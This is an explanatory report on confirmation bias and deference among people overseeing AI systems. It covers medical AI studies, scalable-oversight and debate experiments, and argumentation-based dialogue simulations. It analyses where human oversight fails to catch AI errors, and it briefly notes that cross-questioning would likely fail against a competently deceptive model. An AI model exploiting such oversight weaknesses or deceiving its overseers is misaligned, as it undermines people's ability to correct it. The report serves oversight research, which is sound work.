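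The researchers looked for false confirmation, where an AI's mistake matches one the person has already made. They modelled each final estimate as a mix of the expert's own first estimate and the AI's. When the two were within 15 percentage points and wrong in the same direction, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When they were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The experts were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to theirs, at 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24.

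The choice of cases probably exaggerates this difference. Rosbach and colleagues analysed only cases in which the final estimate was wrong by more than five points. Suppose an expert first says 40%, the AI says 70%, and the true figure is 70%. The case stays in the analysis if she moves only to 50%, but drops out if she adopts the AI's estimate, because her answer is then correct. The analysis therefore leaves out some of the cases in which distant advice had the most influence.

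Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but the experts instead relied more on the AI in general. Their average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it. The distance between the AI's estimate and the expert's first one also became a slightly weaker predictor of how far the final estimate was from the AI's. The researchers suggest that automation bias became dominant. But experts who simply moved a larger fixed share of the way towards every AI estimate would produce both results, so the results are weak evidence for or against confirmation bias.

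### How often people accept a correction

Guidance from Health Education England warns clinicians against accepting AI advice uncritically when it fits their intuition, and against "rejection bias", which is dismissing advice without due consideration when it contradicts their intuition. Rejection bias would prevent an AI from correcting an overseer's mistakes, but how often people reject contrary advice varies widely between experiments.

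*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found that clinicians showed little resistance to an AI system that disagreed with them. They diagnosed ear diseases from images, then saw the AI's recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they accepted the AI's in 79% of those cases. Of the diagnoses they accepted, 96% were correct. In total, after seeing the AI's recommendations, the clinicians corrected 384 mistakes and gave up 46 correct diagnoses, which raised their accuracy by 26 percentage points.

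In that study, professors of otology accepted 66% of the AI recommendations that contradicted them, while senior residents accepted 84% and junior residents 80%. This fits the finding that people who claim more expertise are more sceptical of contrary advice. When the professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of 26 cases, although 26 cases are too few to establish much about experts in general.

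In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and gave a wrong diagnosis in 16% of decisions. In only about 8%, they started with a wrong diagnosis and changed to the right one after a correct suggestion.

A language model's written argument may be harder to ignore than a bare recommendation, but people often resist written arguments too. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answers. The models ranged from GPT-5.1 to small open models and were right in 65% of the 939 trials.

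The participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but it would have been higher if they had adopted every answer the models gave. When they started with a wrong answer and read an analysis that reached the right one, they switched to the right answer only 36.4% of the time. They gave up a right answer only 10.3% of the time after reading an analysis that reached a wrong one.

This resistance could be confirmation bias or a general reluctance to rely on models that were often wrong. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could notice the models' mistakes.

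The results for accuracy are less alarming than those for trust. People prefer advice that agrees with them, yet in both the ear study and the exam study they were more accurate after seeing the AI's advice. In *Exploring the Effects of User Trust in Generative AI* (2025), people who used generative AI often showed signs of confirmation bias, but with no clear effect on the quality of their decisions. The few who did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone often used it to understand the problem, for example by asking for background information.

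One reason for the difference is that advice seldom changes a person's answer when it agrees with them. The extra confidence from such advice does harm when it stops a doctor from ordering a test that would have revealed her mistake. Most of these experiments cannot detect that harm because they end with the participant's second answer and offer no further tests.

### How much agreement should count

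Agreement justifies some extra confidence, because two sources that are at least partly independent are less likely to make the same mistake. How much it justifies depends on how far their mistakes overlap. Suppose Mr L's doctor chooses correctly between two diagnoses 70% of the time, and an AI does so 80% of the time.

| Overlap of mistakes | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that they are right when they agree | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree |
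|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 56% | 6% | 90% | 63% |
| The AI also makes half of the doctor's mistakes | 65% | 15% | 81% | 75% |
| The AI makes only mistakes that the doctor also makes | 70% | 20% | 78% | 100% |

If the AI's mistakes are independent of the doctor's, agreement should raise her confidence in her diagnosis from 70% to 90%. If the AI makes only mistakes that she also makes, agreement should raise it to just 78%. The more their mistakes overlap, the more attention she should pay when the AI disagrees with her. Someone with confirmation bias is likely to give agreement too much weight and disagreement too little.

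The doctor cannot see the overlap by looking at one case. It may be large if she and the AI learned from the same textbooks, or if the AI was given notes in which she already mentions depression. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people became confident after hearing several agreeing opinions that largely repeated one another, and discounted independent opinions that conflicted. If people treat an AI's opinion the same way, they may take its agreement as independent support even when it largely repeats their own view.

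But a large number of false confirmations doesn't prove that overseers are biased. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Two-thirds of all errors occurred when the AI confirmed a wrong judgment, and almost none of the physicians changed their minds in those cases. Even an unbiased physician has little reason to change her mind when a usually reliable system agrees with her. In the second row of the table, a doctor who follows the AI whenever they disagree is wrong in 20% of cases, and in three-quarters of those, she and the AI have made the same mistake.

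People sometimes abandon a correct view even after an AI supports it. In the study of middle ear diseases, clinicians gave up 46 correct diagnoses, 33 of which had matched the AI's recommendation.

### Approving the explanation one expected

An AI's explanation can also mislead people about how the system reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches how the model made its decision, and plausible if it fits human intuition. Suppose a system diagnoses depression and highlights the word "tearful" in Mr L's file. His doctor approves, because she would have picked the same word. But the system may have relied on the name of the clinic that referred him, which mostly treats depression. It would then misdiagnose some other patients from that clinic, and she couldn't tell this from the explanation.

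*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, which named this "explanation confirmation bias", first collected 156 explanations from 40 people, who answered questions about short texts and explained the answers by highlighting words or writing a sentence. Another 136 people then saw an AI's answers, half of them wrong by design. Some saw the human explanations, while others saw highlights calculated from a model, explanations by ChatGPT or no explanation at all.

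Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than the calculated ones, although the two overlapped little. The people who made the human highlights marked words that seemed relevant to them and could not see how the model worked. Their highlights could be faithful to the model only where it happened to rely on the same words, so the higher ratings must have come from something other than faithfulness.

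People who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations also did worse at the task. This is partly because the AI was wrong half the time, so distrusting it helped, and the result might not hold for a more accurate system. The lowest-rated explanations came from integrated gradients, a method that calculates how much each word contributed to the model's output. People who saw these explanations performed best on average, though the differences in performance between the groups were not statistically significant.

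Participants rated explanations of correct answers as more helpful and of higher quality than explanations of wrong ones, so the ratings gave some indication of whether the AI was right. But they don't show whether an explanation is faithful, since a model can reach a correct answer for a bad reason and still produce an explanation that people like.

People can also use an AI's explanation to defend a decision they have already made. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Wysocki in which participants decided whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. The participants used the AI's explanations to justify their first decisions, but kept those decisions when the explanations contradicted them. In *Improving Trust in AI with Mitigating Confirmation Bias*, Ha and Kim tested types of explanation together with ways of reducing bias. They report that giving users information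 in advance reduced the bias. More trust, the goal named in the paper's title, is an improvement for an overseer only when the AI is trustworthy.

### Testing explanations when people can guess the answer

Researchers can test an explanation by asking people to use it to predict what the model will do. This is a better test than asking whether they like the explanation, but people can pass it without the explanation if the model usually gives the answer they would have given themselves.

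González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, therefore included a model that behaved strangely. It answered each question with the first place in the accompanying text where the question's last word appeared. The other model had learned to answer normally. The 123 participants read questions and texts, predicted which words a model would choose, and then saw its actual choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the ten words that mattered most to the model according to either integrated gradients or a simpler method, plain gradients. For some questions, the researchers added a distracting sentence that tends to fool models but not people.

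The table gives the share of correct predictions after each participant's first 15 questions, which the researchers treated as practice.

| Model and text | No explanation | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model, original text | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Normal model, distracting sentence | 38% | 52% | 49% |
| Strange model, original text | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| Strange model, distracting sentence | 12% | 63% | 72% |

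Without an explanation, participants correctly predicted the strange model's choice on the original texts only 16% of the time. They predicted that it would choose the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, even though they had repeatedly seen it choose something else. González and colleagues see this as a sign of belief bias, because people predicted what they thought was true. Both kinds of highlighting helped participants notice what the model was doing.

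Integrated gradients gave better results for the normal model, but plain gradients gave better results for the strange one. A researcher who tested only the normal model would therefore have chosen the method less useful for understanding a model with an unexpected rule, which is the kind of model an overseer most needs explained. The models were small by current standards, so the ranking of the two methods may not carry over to newer systems. But the same flaw could affect any test in which people can guess the model's answer from what they already believe.

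User ratings are an even worse test, because people can rate an explanation highly without predicting anything. Training a language model on such ratings would reward reasons that readers expected to see, whether or not those reasons affected the model's answer. Changing the input is a more direct check. To find out whether "tearful" affected Mr L's diagnosis, someone can delete the word from his file, run the system again and see whether the diagnosis changes.

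## What happens when overseers expect the AI to be right?

The people in the medical experiments usually had their own view, which the AI confirmed or contradicted. Someone overseeing a very capable system may have no view on the question but expect the system to be right most of the time. Recchia and colleagues studied people in this position. They reanalysed an earlier experiment with more hopeful results, then ran two experiments of their own.

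### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

The earlier experiment tested sandwiching, an idea Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model, and the experts only mark the results. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a relaxed version in which an answer key replaced the experts. Participants chatted with a language model however they liked and then chose one of four answers. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others came from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each.

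| Share of correct answers | Exam questions (MMLU) | Stories (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, using the best-rated of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

These figures come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had hired five for each, but excluded one from each group who, working alone, did far better than the others and also beat the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which an overseer of a real system would not. On the exam questions, access to the model raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, a little more than their accuracy justified.

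The participants thought that cross-examining the model had helped. They asked it for facts and definitions, put each possible answer to it as a separate true-or-false question, and reset the chat to see whether it would contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues counted the messages in the transcripts. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended with a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. The gap was wider when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model, at 3.6 messages compared with 5.8. On the stories, the number of messages made no clear difference.

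Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the exam questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. A rough calculation, which is in neither paper, shows that Bowman's participants could have scored about as well as they did this way, without assessing any arguments. To score 57% on four-option questions by knowing some answers and guessing the others, a person has to know about 43% of the answers. If she answers those questions herself and copies the model on the rest, and the model is right on 57% of the ones she copies, she will score about 76%, almost exactly what Bowman's participants scored.

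The message counts are weaker evidence, because people probably ask more about hard questions, which they get wrong more often however well they ask. Recchia and colleagues also argue that the strategy would not have helped with the stories, because nobody had time to read one in full. But people working alone got 49% of those questions right, about twice what guessing would give, and the same calculation predicts a score of 72% for people who defer on the rest. The participants scored 77%. Some wrote in their notes that they asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story, so they were checking its claims.

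Deferring in this way stops being oversight as models improve. In the calculation, the model gets 43 of 100 exam questions wrong, and the person corrects the roughly 18 she knows the answers to. Now suppose that a better model gets only ten questions wrong, and she can't answer any of those ten. She copies all ten mistakes. Together they score 90%, the same as the model alone, and her discernment is zero. A developer who trained the model on her verdicts would be training it on its own answers.

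### Questioning the model

For their preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer, so that prior knowledge would help very little. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model, GPT-3.5, was right on three of each person's four questions, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time. Participants gave a first estimate, questioned the model, and gave a final estimate. Their instructions included the tips from Bowman's participants. Half of them also read two arguments by the model before they began, one for each answer.

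People were right 55% of the time before they consulted the model, which was right 75% of the time. Those who only questioned the model were then right 69% of the time, significantly less often than if they had always agreed with it. Those who had also read the two arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not clearly different from the model's score.

Recchia and colleagues' extended version of the paper allows a more detailed breakdown. The model was wrong on one question per participant, 192 in all, and people ended with the right answer on 72 of these, or 38%. Since their overall accuracy was 71%, they must have ended with the right answer on about 82% of the questions the model got right. If we ignore ties, their discernment was about 20 points. Correcting the model's mistakes raised their accuracy by about 9 points, but abandoning its correct answers lowered it by about 13.

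The researchers then read the 72 conversations in which people had done better than the model. In 20, the model had argued for the right answer this time. Another 12 involved slips, outside help, prior knowledge or people who had learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, the person had found contradictions in the model's replies or pieced together the right answer from them. Questioning therefore exposed about a fifth of the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competently deceptive model or one whose false beliefs are consistent.

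Reading both arguments helped most on the questions the model got wrong, where readers were significantly more accurate. The researchers found no matching loss on the other questions, but they had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. The arguments also made people less ready to follow the model. On average, people who read them multiplied the odds of the model's answer by about 3, compared with about 5 for people who didn't. Even so, the people who hadn't read them gave slightly better probabilities overall, because confidently following the model scores well when it is usually right. Debates with several rounds, in which each side can answer the other, may help more than a single pair of arguments.

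### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the preliminary experiment could not look anything up and spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Twelve questions were on contract law, twelve on evidence law, twelve on surgery and twelve on translation into Lojban. GPT-4 had answered 36 of the 48 correctly. Participants gave estimates before and after reading GPT-4's answer, and again after about 20 minutes of searching the web without generative AI.

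Half the participants also received research guidelines: six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For example, one task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in the verb. GPT-4 chose *klaku*, saying that the alternative, *krixa*, means "scream". In its guidelines, GPT-4 gave high priority to looking up both words and low priority to asking whether an idiom might affect the translation.

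The guidelines didn't help. People with them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without them and 75% for GPT-4 alone. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with guidelines did significantly worse (72% compared with 74%). In the second wave, people earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer, and the difference disappeared.

One likely reason is that many of the guidelines were poor. Experts reviewed those for the twelve questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and on average they thought that only 39% of them would be likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was only 55%. This is a general difficulty with asking a model how to check its own work, since its list of checks may miss the same things it overlooked in its answer.

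Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. The narrower spread in the main groups is what we would expect if most people followed GPT-4 most of the time. However, the group without AI answers was very small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

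Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Based on a rough calculation from the published averages, people without guidelines multiplied the odds they gave GPT-4's answer by about 7 between their first and last estimates when it was right, and by about 3.5 when it was wrong. Someone who began undecided would therefore have finished about 88% sure of a right answer and 78% sure of a wrong one. People with guidelines became just as confident in the wrong answers but less confident in the right ones.

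### Is the rise in confidence confirmation bias?

Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as confirmation bias. They suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. But some rise is reasonable, because failing to find a contradiction is some evidence, though weak, that an answer is right.

Suppose a participant thinks GPT-4 has a 75% chance of being right. She expects to find no contradiction in 20 minutes of research for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If she finds none, she should multiply her odds of 3:1 by 0.95/0.80, which gives a probability of about 78%. If she does find one, she should multiply her original odds by 0.05/0.20, which gives about 43%.

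| GPT-4's answer | Finds no contradiction (belief rises to 78%) | Finds a contradiction (belief falls to 43%) | Average belief after research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 95% | 5% | 76% |
| Wrong | 80% | 20% | 71% |

So a participant who becomes more confident in a wrong answer isn't necessarily biased. The average change across participants is better evidence. If people start with the right level of trust and know how good their searches are, research should lower their average confidence in wrong answers, because some of them will find the mistake. In Recchia's experiment, average confidence in wrong answers went up.

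Explanations other than bias are still possible. People may have been too cautious when they first read GPT-4's answer. The published averages suggest that someone who began undecided would have been only about 69% sure the answer was right before doing the research, although GPT-4's record justified 75%. Some of the later rise in confidence could have been a delayed response to the answer itself. People may also have found misleading web pages on the same questions that GPT-4 got wrong, in which case a fair-minded reader without legal or medical training would have gone wrong too. Randomising whether the AI argued for the right or the wrong answer to each question would help to separate these explanations from bias.

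The participants' written reasons provide more direct evidence of bias. One participant was 100% sure of a wrong answer because they had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". In the example above, the same finding justifies 78% confidence. It would justify raising confidence from 75% to 99% only if the search failed to find contrary information for fewer than 3% of wrong answers. The experts' low opinion of the guidelines suggests that it would fail for many more.

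Another participant had not understood the legal question and leaned towards GPT-4's answer because they thought AI is usually right. Such deference is reasonable for someone with no other evidence, but it is a reason to stay at 75% confidence rather than go higher. A third followed the guidelines to see whether the results matched GPT-4's answer, found that they did, and became more confident. That is closer to confirmation bias, because an answer can contain several true statements and still reach the wrong conclusion.

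The instructions may have encouraged this kind of checking. People in the first wave who had time left over were told to verify specific claims in GPT-4's answer. But people in the second wave, who didn't get that instruction and were paid for being right, also became more confident in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues chose the written comments as especially clear examples, so the comments show that such reasoning occurred but not how common it was. The safest conclusion is that people gave too much weight to a search that had found nothing wrong. Some probably did so because they were looking for support, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

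Better checks would make a clean result more informative. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a protocol in which a person accepts an answer only after it passes checks that each have a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If a search still cleared 95% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones, a clean result would raise a person's confidence in an answer from 75% to about 93%. It would take about nine of the weaker searches to do the same, and only if they missed mistakes independently of one another. Nine searches that lead to the same few websites would raise confidence much less, because they would tend to miss the same mistakes.

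### Deference as a baseline

Recchia and colleagues argue that anyone testing an oversight method should check whether it beats simply agreeing with the AI. This is easy to do in ordinary consultancy, but in open consultancy a judge who always agrees is as accurate as the AI. When they wrote, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than judges in open consultancy with a frontier model. They also cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. In those experiments, when the AI was better than people at a task, people working with it usually did worse than the AI alone.

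The more accurate the AI is, the harder it is for an overseer to do better than blind agreement. Suppose she catches half of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she beats blind agreement as long as she rejects fewer than one in six of its right answers. If it is right 95% of the time, she has to reject fewer than about one in 38. An overseer who does worse than blind agreement can still be worth having if a missed mistake does much more harm than an unnecessary check.

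Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple methods and questions with two possible answers, and say the bias may be weaker with stronger methods or expert judges. Both models are also old, dating from 2023. A newer model would probably write better research guidelines, but it would also make fewer obvious mistakes and give people more reason to expect it to be right. These changes could have opposite effects on oversight.

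Later experiments have used newer models, but they address slightly different questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 with 507 people across five experiments. People's accuracy improved with debate but not with consultancy, where it went from 51.25% to 48.75%. But this was ordinary consultancy, in which the AI can be made to argue for a false answer, so the result is little evidence about people who have good reason to expect the AI to be right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with a fairer form of consultancy that drops this requirement, but its judges are AI models.

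Using an AI judge might not remove the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself. Suppressing the influence of such claims also removed some helpful corrections, so telling a judge to ignore everything it was told beforehand may reduce its accuracy.

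## How does an argumentation-based explanation dialogue work with a biased listener?

Recchia and colleagues' participants became surer of GPT-4's answers, but their slider settings cannot show which of its claims persuaded them or how much weight they gave each one. Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents reasoning as a network of arguments, write explanation dialogues in a form that makes both visible. Each reason is a separate item with a number for its strength, so anyone can calculate how a given amount of bias changes the outcome. Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, built a model of this kind for exchanges between a machine and a human, and used it to simulate humans with confirmation bias.

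### Computing the strength of a claim

An argumentation framework is a graph in which each node is an argument and each edge shows that one argument attacks or supports another. One argument, e, is the claim in dispute. Every other argument must attack or support e, directly or through a chain of arguments, and no chain may loop back on itself. Each argument has a base score from 0 to 1, the strength someone gives it before considering what attacks or supports it. Rago and colleagues call these scores "biases", but a base score is only a starting opinion and may be reasonable.

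Their worked example uses letters instead of real arguments. The table below uses the scores and links from that example, but the arguments about Mr L, whose doctor suspects depression, were written for this report. A dash means that the doctor or the machine doesn't have the argument at the start.

| Argument | Link | Doctor's base score | Machine's base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| e: Mr L has severe depression | the claim in dispute | 0.6 | 0.7 |
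| a: His memory problems point to Alzheimer's | attacks e | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| b: He is often sad and close to tears | supports e | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| c: He did badly on a memory test | supports a | – | 0.6 |
| d: Depressed people forget things too | attacks a | 0.6 | – |
| f: He may have taken an overdose | supports b | 0.5 | – |

Both sides compute the strength of e with a rule called DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debates. Arguments that nothing attacks or supports keep their base scores. The calculation then works inwards towards e, with two steps at each argument:

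1. Combine the strengths of its attackers into one total, and do the same for its supporters. Two strengths *x* and *y* combine to *x* + *y* − *xy*, and any further ones join the total in the same way. With no attackers or no supporters, that total is 0.
2. If the attack total is at least as large as the support total, strength = base − base × (attack − support). Otherwise, strength = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack).

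Two attackers with strengths of 0.5 and 0.2 therefore combine to 0.6 instead of 0.7, and no number of attackers can bring the total above 1. For the doctor, the calculation is:

- a: 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32
- b: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6
- e: 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.32) = 0.712

A strength above 0.5 counts as a positive stance on e, and a strength below 0.5 as a negative one. The doctor's stance is positive. The machine has the memory test but none of the doctor's extra arguments, so it computes strengths of 0.92 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.336 for e. Its base score for e was higher than the doctor's, but its stance is negative because it has different arguments.

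### One exchange with a biased doctor

Rago and colleagues call their dialogue an argumentative exchange. The doctor and the machine each have a private graph, and they share a public graph that at first contains only e. At each turn, one or both can add attacks or supports from their private graphs to the public graph. The other side must copy anything new into its private graph, but it chooses its own base score for each new argument. Neither side sees the other's scores, though each knows the other's stance. The exchange is resolved when their stances match, and unresolved if both run out of things to add before then.

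In the example, the machine begins with argument a and the doctor with argument b. Both already have these arguments, so nothing changes. The machine then adds c, the memory test, and its effect on the doctor depends on the base score she gives it.

| Doctor's base score for c | Strength of a | Strength of e | Her stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.648 | depression |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.528 | depression |
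| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.468 | not depression |
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.432 | not depression |

The first and last rows are cases from Rago and colleagues, and the others follow from the same rule. In the first row, they print 0.32 as the strength of a, but the rule gives 0.48, which is also the value needed to get their 0.648 for e. The tipping point is a score of about 0.56.

In the simulations, confirmation bias is a fixed amount subtracted from the score that the human would otherwise give a new argument. Suppose the doctor would score the memory test at 0.7 without bias, but subtracts 0.2 because it contradicts her. The strength of e is then 0.528 instead of 0.468, and she keeps her diagnosis. This much bias changes the outcome only if her unbiased score is between about 0.56 and 0.76, because a weaker argument would fail even without the bias and a stronger one would succeed despite it. If her unbiased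 score were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the bias would reduce the machine's chance of changing her stance from about 44% to 24%.

One more argument could make up the difference. If the machine also had a brain scan to support *a*, and the doctor subtracted 0.2 from her score for that too, she would change her stance as long as her fair score for the scan was above about 0.32. Bias therefore slows correction without preventing it, as in the Bayesian model with the weight *w*, but the two models treat weak arguments differently. Subtracting 0.2 removes two-thirds of a score of 0.3 but less than a quarter of a score of 0.9, while *w* removes the same share of the log likelihood ratio from every contrary argument.

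Counting only changes of stance also misses changes in strength that leave the stance the same. If a doctor's strength for e falls from 0.712 to 0.528, the exchange counts as a failure, although she might now be willing to order another test. A much smaller fall, from 0.51 to 0.49, counts as a success because it changes her stance. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that very close values can fall into different categories and suggest finer categories for future work.

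### Choosing what to say

The simplest strategy in the simulations, called "shallow", imitates a typical one-shot explanation. The machine gives its strongest direct arguments for or against e, up to a fixed number, and the human says nothing.

With the "greedy" strategy, the two sides take turns adding one argument at a time. The speaker picks the available argument with the highest strength in its own private graph, and may use it to support its earlier arguments or attack the other side's. With the "counterfactual" strategy, the speaker uses its own base scores to work out how much each available argument would change e in the public graph, and picks the one with the largest effect in its favour.

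In the example, after the machine has mentioned the memory test, the doctor can reply with d, that depressed people forget things too, or with f, the possible overdose. A greedy doctor chooses d because she gives it the higher score. If the machine also scores d at 0.6, its strength for e rises from 0.336 to only 0.42, and the two still disagree. A counterfactual doctor chooses f because she calculates that it would raise the strength of e by 0.24, while d would raise it by 0.216. If the machine also scores f at 0.5, its strength for e rises to 0.546, and the exchange is resolved.

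Rago and colleagues present this as a success for the counterfactual strategy. In Mr L's case, however, the machine's diagnosis was right, and the doctor's arguments have just changed it.

The score a machine gives to human arguments also matters. In the simulations, the machine gave every human argument the same score, either 0, 0.5 or 1. Rago and colleagues call a machine credulous if it gives them all a score of 1. If the doctor tells a credulous machine that depressed people forget things too, its strength for e rises to 0.644. An ordinary objection like this is enough to reverse the machine's diagnosis, regardless of how good the objection is.

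### What the simulations found

For each simulated dispute, the researchers generated a graph of 30 arguments and randomly made half of the links attacks and the other half supports. They gave the machine and the human 15 of these arguments each, with random base scores, and randomly chose a rule for each side to compute strength. The rule was either DF-QuAD or one of three alternatives, because real people may weigh arguments in different ways. The researchers repeated this until the two sides disagreed about e. They ran 1,000 simulations for each setting.

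One-shot explanations rarely changed the human's stance. Without confirmation bias, a machine that could give one argument resolved 5.4% of disputes. This rose to 9.6% with two arguments and 13.0% with three, but further arguments made no clear difference. With up to four, the results for increasing amounts of bias were:

| Subtracted from each new argument | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
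| Disputes resolved | 13.9% | 11.2% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

The strongest bias cancelled the benefit of giving four arguments instead of one. Only the first two falls were statistically significant by the researchers' standard, but the other changes were also falls.

In the remaining simulations, the human subtracted 0.2 and could argue back with the counterfactual strategy. Rago and colleagues report how many disputes were resolved and, of those, how many ended with the human adopting the machine's original stance. Multiplying the two figures shows who changed sides, except in any cases where both ended at exactly 0.5. The last two columns of the table give the results of this calculation, which is not in the paper.

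| Machine's strategy | Machine's score for human arguments | Disputes resolved | Human changed sides | Machine changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, human silent | – | 8.6% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Greedy | 0 | 18.8% | 14.9% | 3.9% |
| Greedy | 0.5 | 42.2% | 13.3% | 28.9% |
| Greedy | 1 | 55.5% | 11.3% | 44.2% |
| Counterfactual | 0.5 | 48.4% | 20.1% | 28.3% |

Greedy dialogue resolved more than twice the share of disputes that one-shot explanation did, but the greedy machine also gave more arguments. When the researchers limited it to four arguments, like the one-shot machine, it resolved 11.9% of disputes. By the same calculation, the human changed sides in about 9.4% of disputes, hardly more than the 8.6% under one-shot explanation. Most of the additional persuasion therefore came from giving more arguments.

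Letting the machine learn from the human had a much larger effect on resolution, but none of the gain came from persuading the human. As the machine's score for human arguments rose from 0 to 1, the share of disputes in which the human changed sides fell from 14.9% to 11.3%. The machine changed sides about eleven times as often. It was mostly moving to the side that the human's bias favoured, so the higher resolution rate doesn't show that this dialogue was better at overcoming the bias.

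The counterfactual machine changed the human's stance in 20.1% of disputes, compared with 13.3% for a greedy machine that gave human arguments the same score of 0.5. The two machines changed their own stances about equally often.

Even a machine that gave every human argument a score of 0 sometimes changed sides. One possible reason is that a new argument can start with a score of 0 and still gain strength from supporting arguments the machine already had.

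### Agreement is not correction

The simulations don't specify whether e is true, so they can show that two sides ended in agreement, but not that either corrected a mistake. Because the arguments and scores are random, being right would not give a side better arguments.

Suppose, as an invented illustration, that the machine is right in 75% of disputes and that this has no effect on who wins the argument. Applying this to the simulation results gives:

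| Greedy machine's score for human arguments | Both end up right | Both end up wrong | Still disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 7% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| 1 | 20% | 36% | 45% |

The credulous machine resolves the most disputes, but nearly two-thirds of its agreements are on the wrong answer. The machine that scores human arguments at 0 reaches far fewer agreements, but most of them are on the right answer. An overseer would do better to accept the machine's answer in every dispute, which would make her right 75% of the time.

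Real disputes may go better than those in the model, because there may be more good evidence for a true claim than for a false one. For example, Mr L is more likely to do badly on a memory test if he has Alzheimer's. But this advantage depends on what evidence exists and how well people judge arguments, and the model includes neither. Researchers have to test real people on questions with known answers to find out how large the advantage is.

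The model also assumes that both sides are truthful, but only in the sense that they may not add an attack or support that is missing from their own private graph. They may leave things out, and the strategies depend on this, because a machine arguing against depression never volunteers an argument for it.

Another assumption is that when both sides know two arguments, they agree on whether one attacks or supports the other. The doctor may dispute how much weight the memory test deserves, but not that it counts in favour of Alzheimer's. A real doctor might reply that any distressed patient would do badly on such a test, so it favours neither diagnosis. Rago and colleagues leave for future work how this assumption affects dialogues with real people.

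Every exchange also starts with a disagreement. The model therefore leaves out cases in which the machine confirms the doctor's wrong diagnosis and she becomes more confident in it. If both sides start with a positive stance on depression, they have nothing to resolve, however weak their reasons are. To catch shared mistakes with such dialogues, an overseer would have to start one even when she agreed with the machine.

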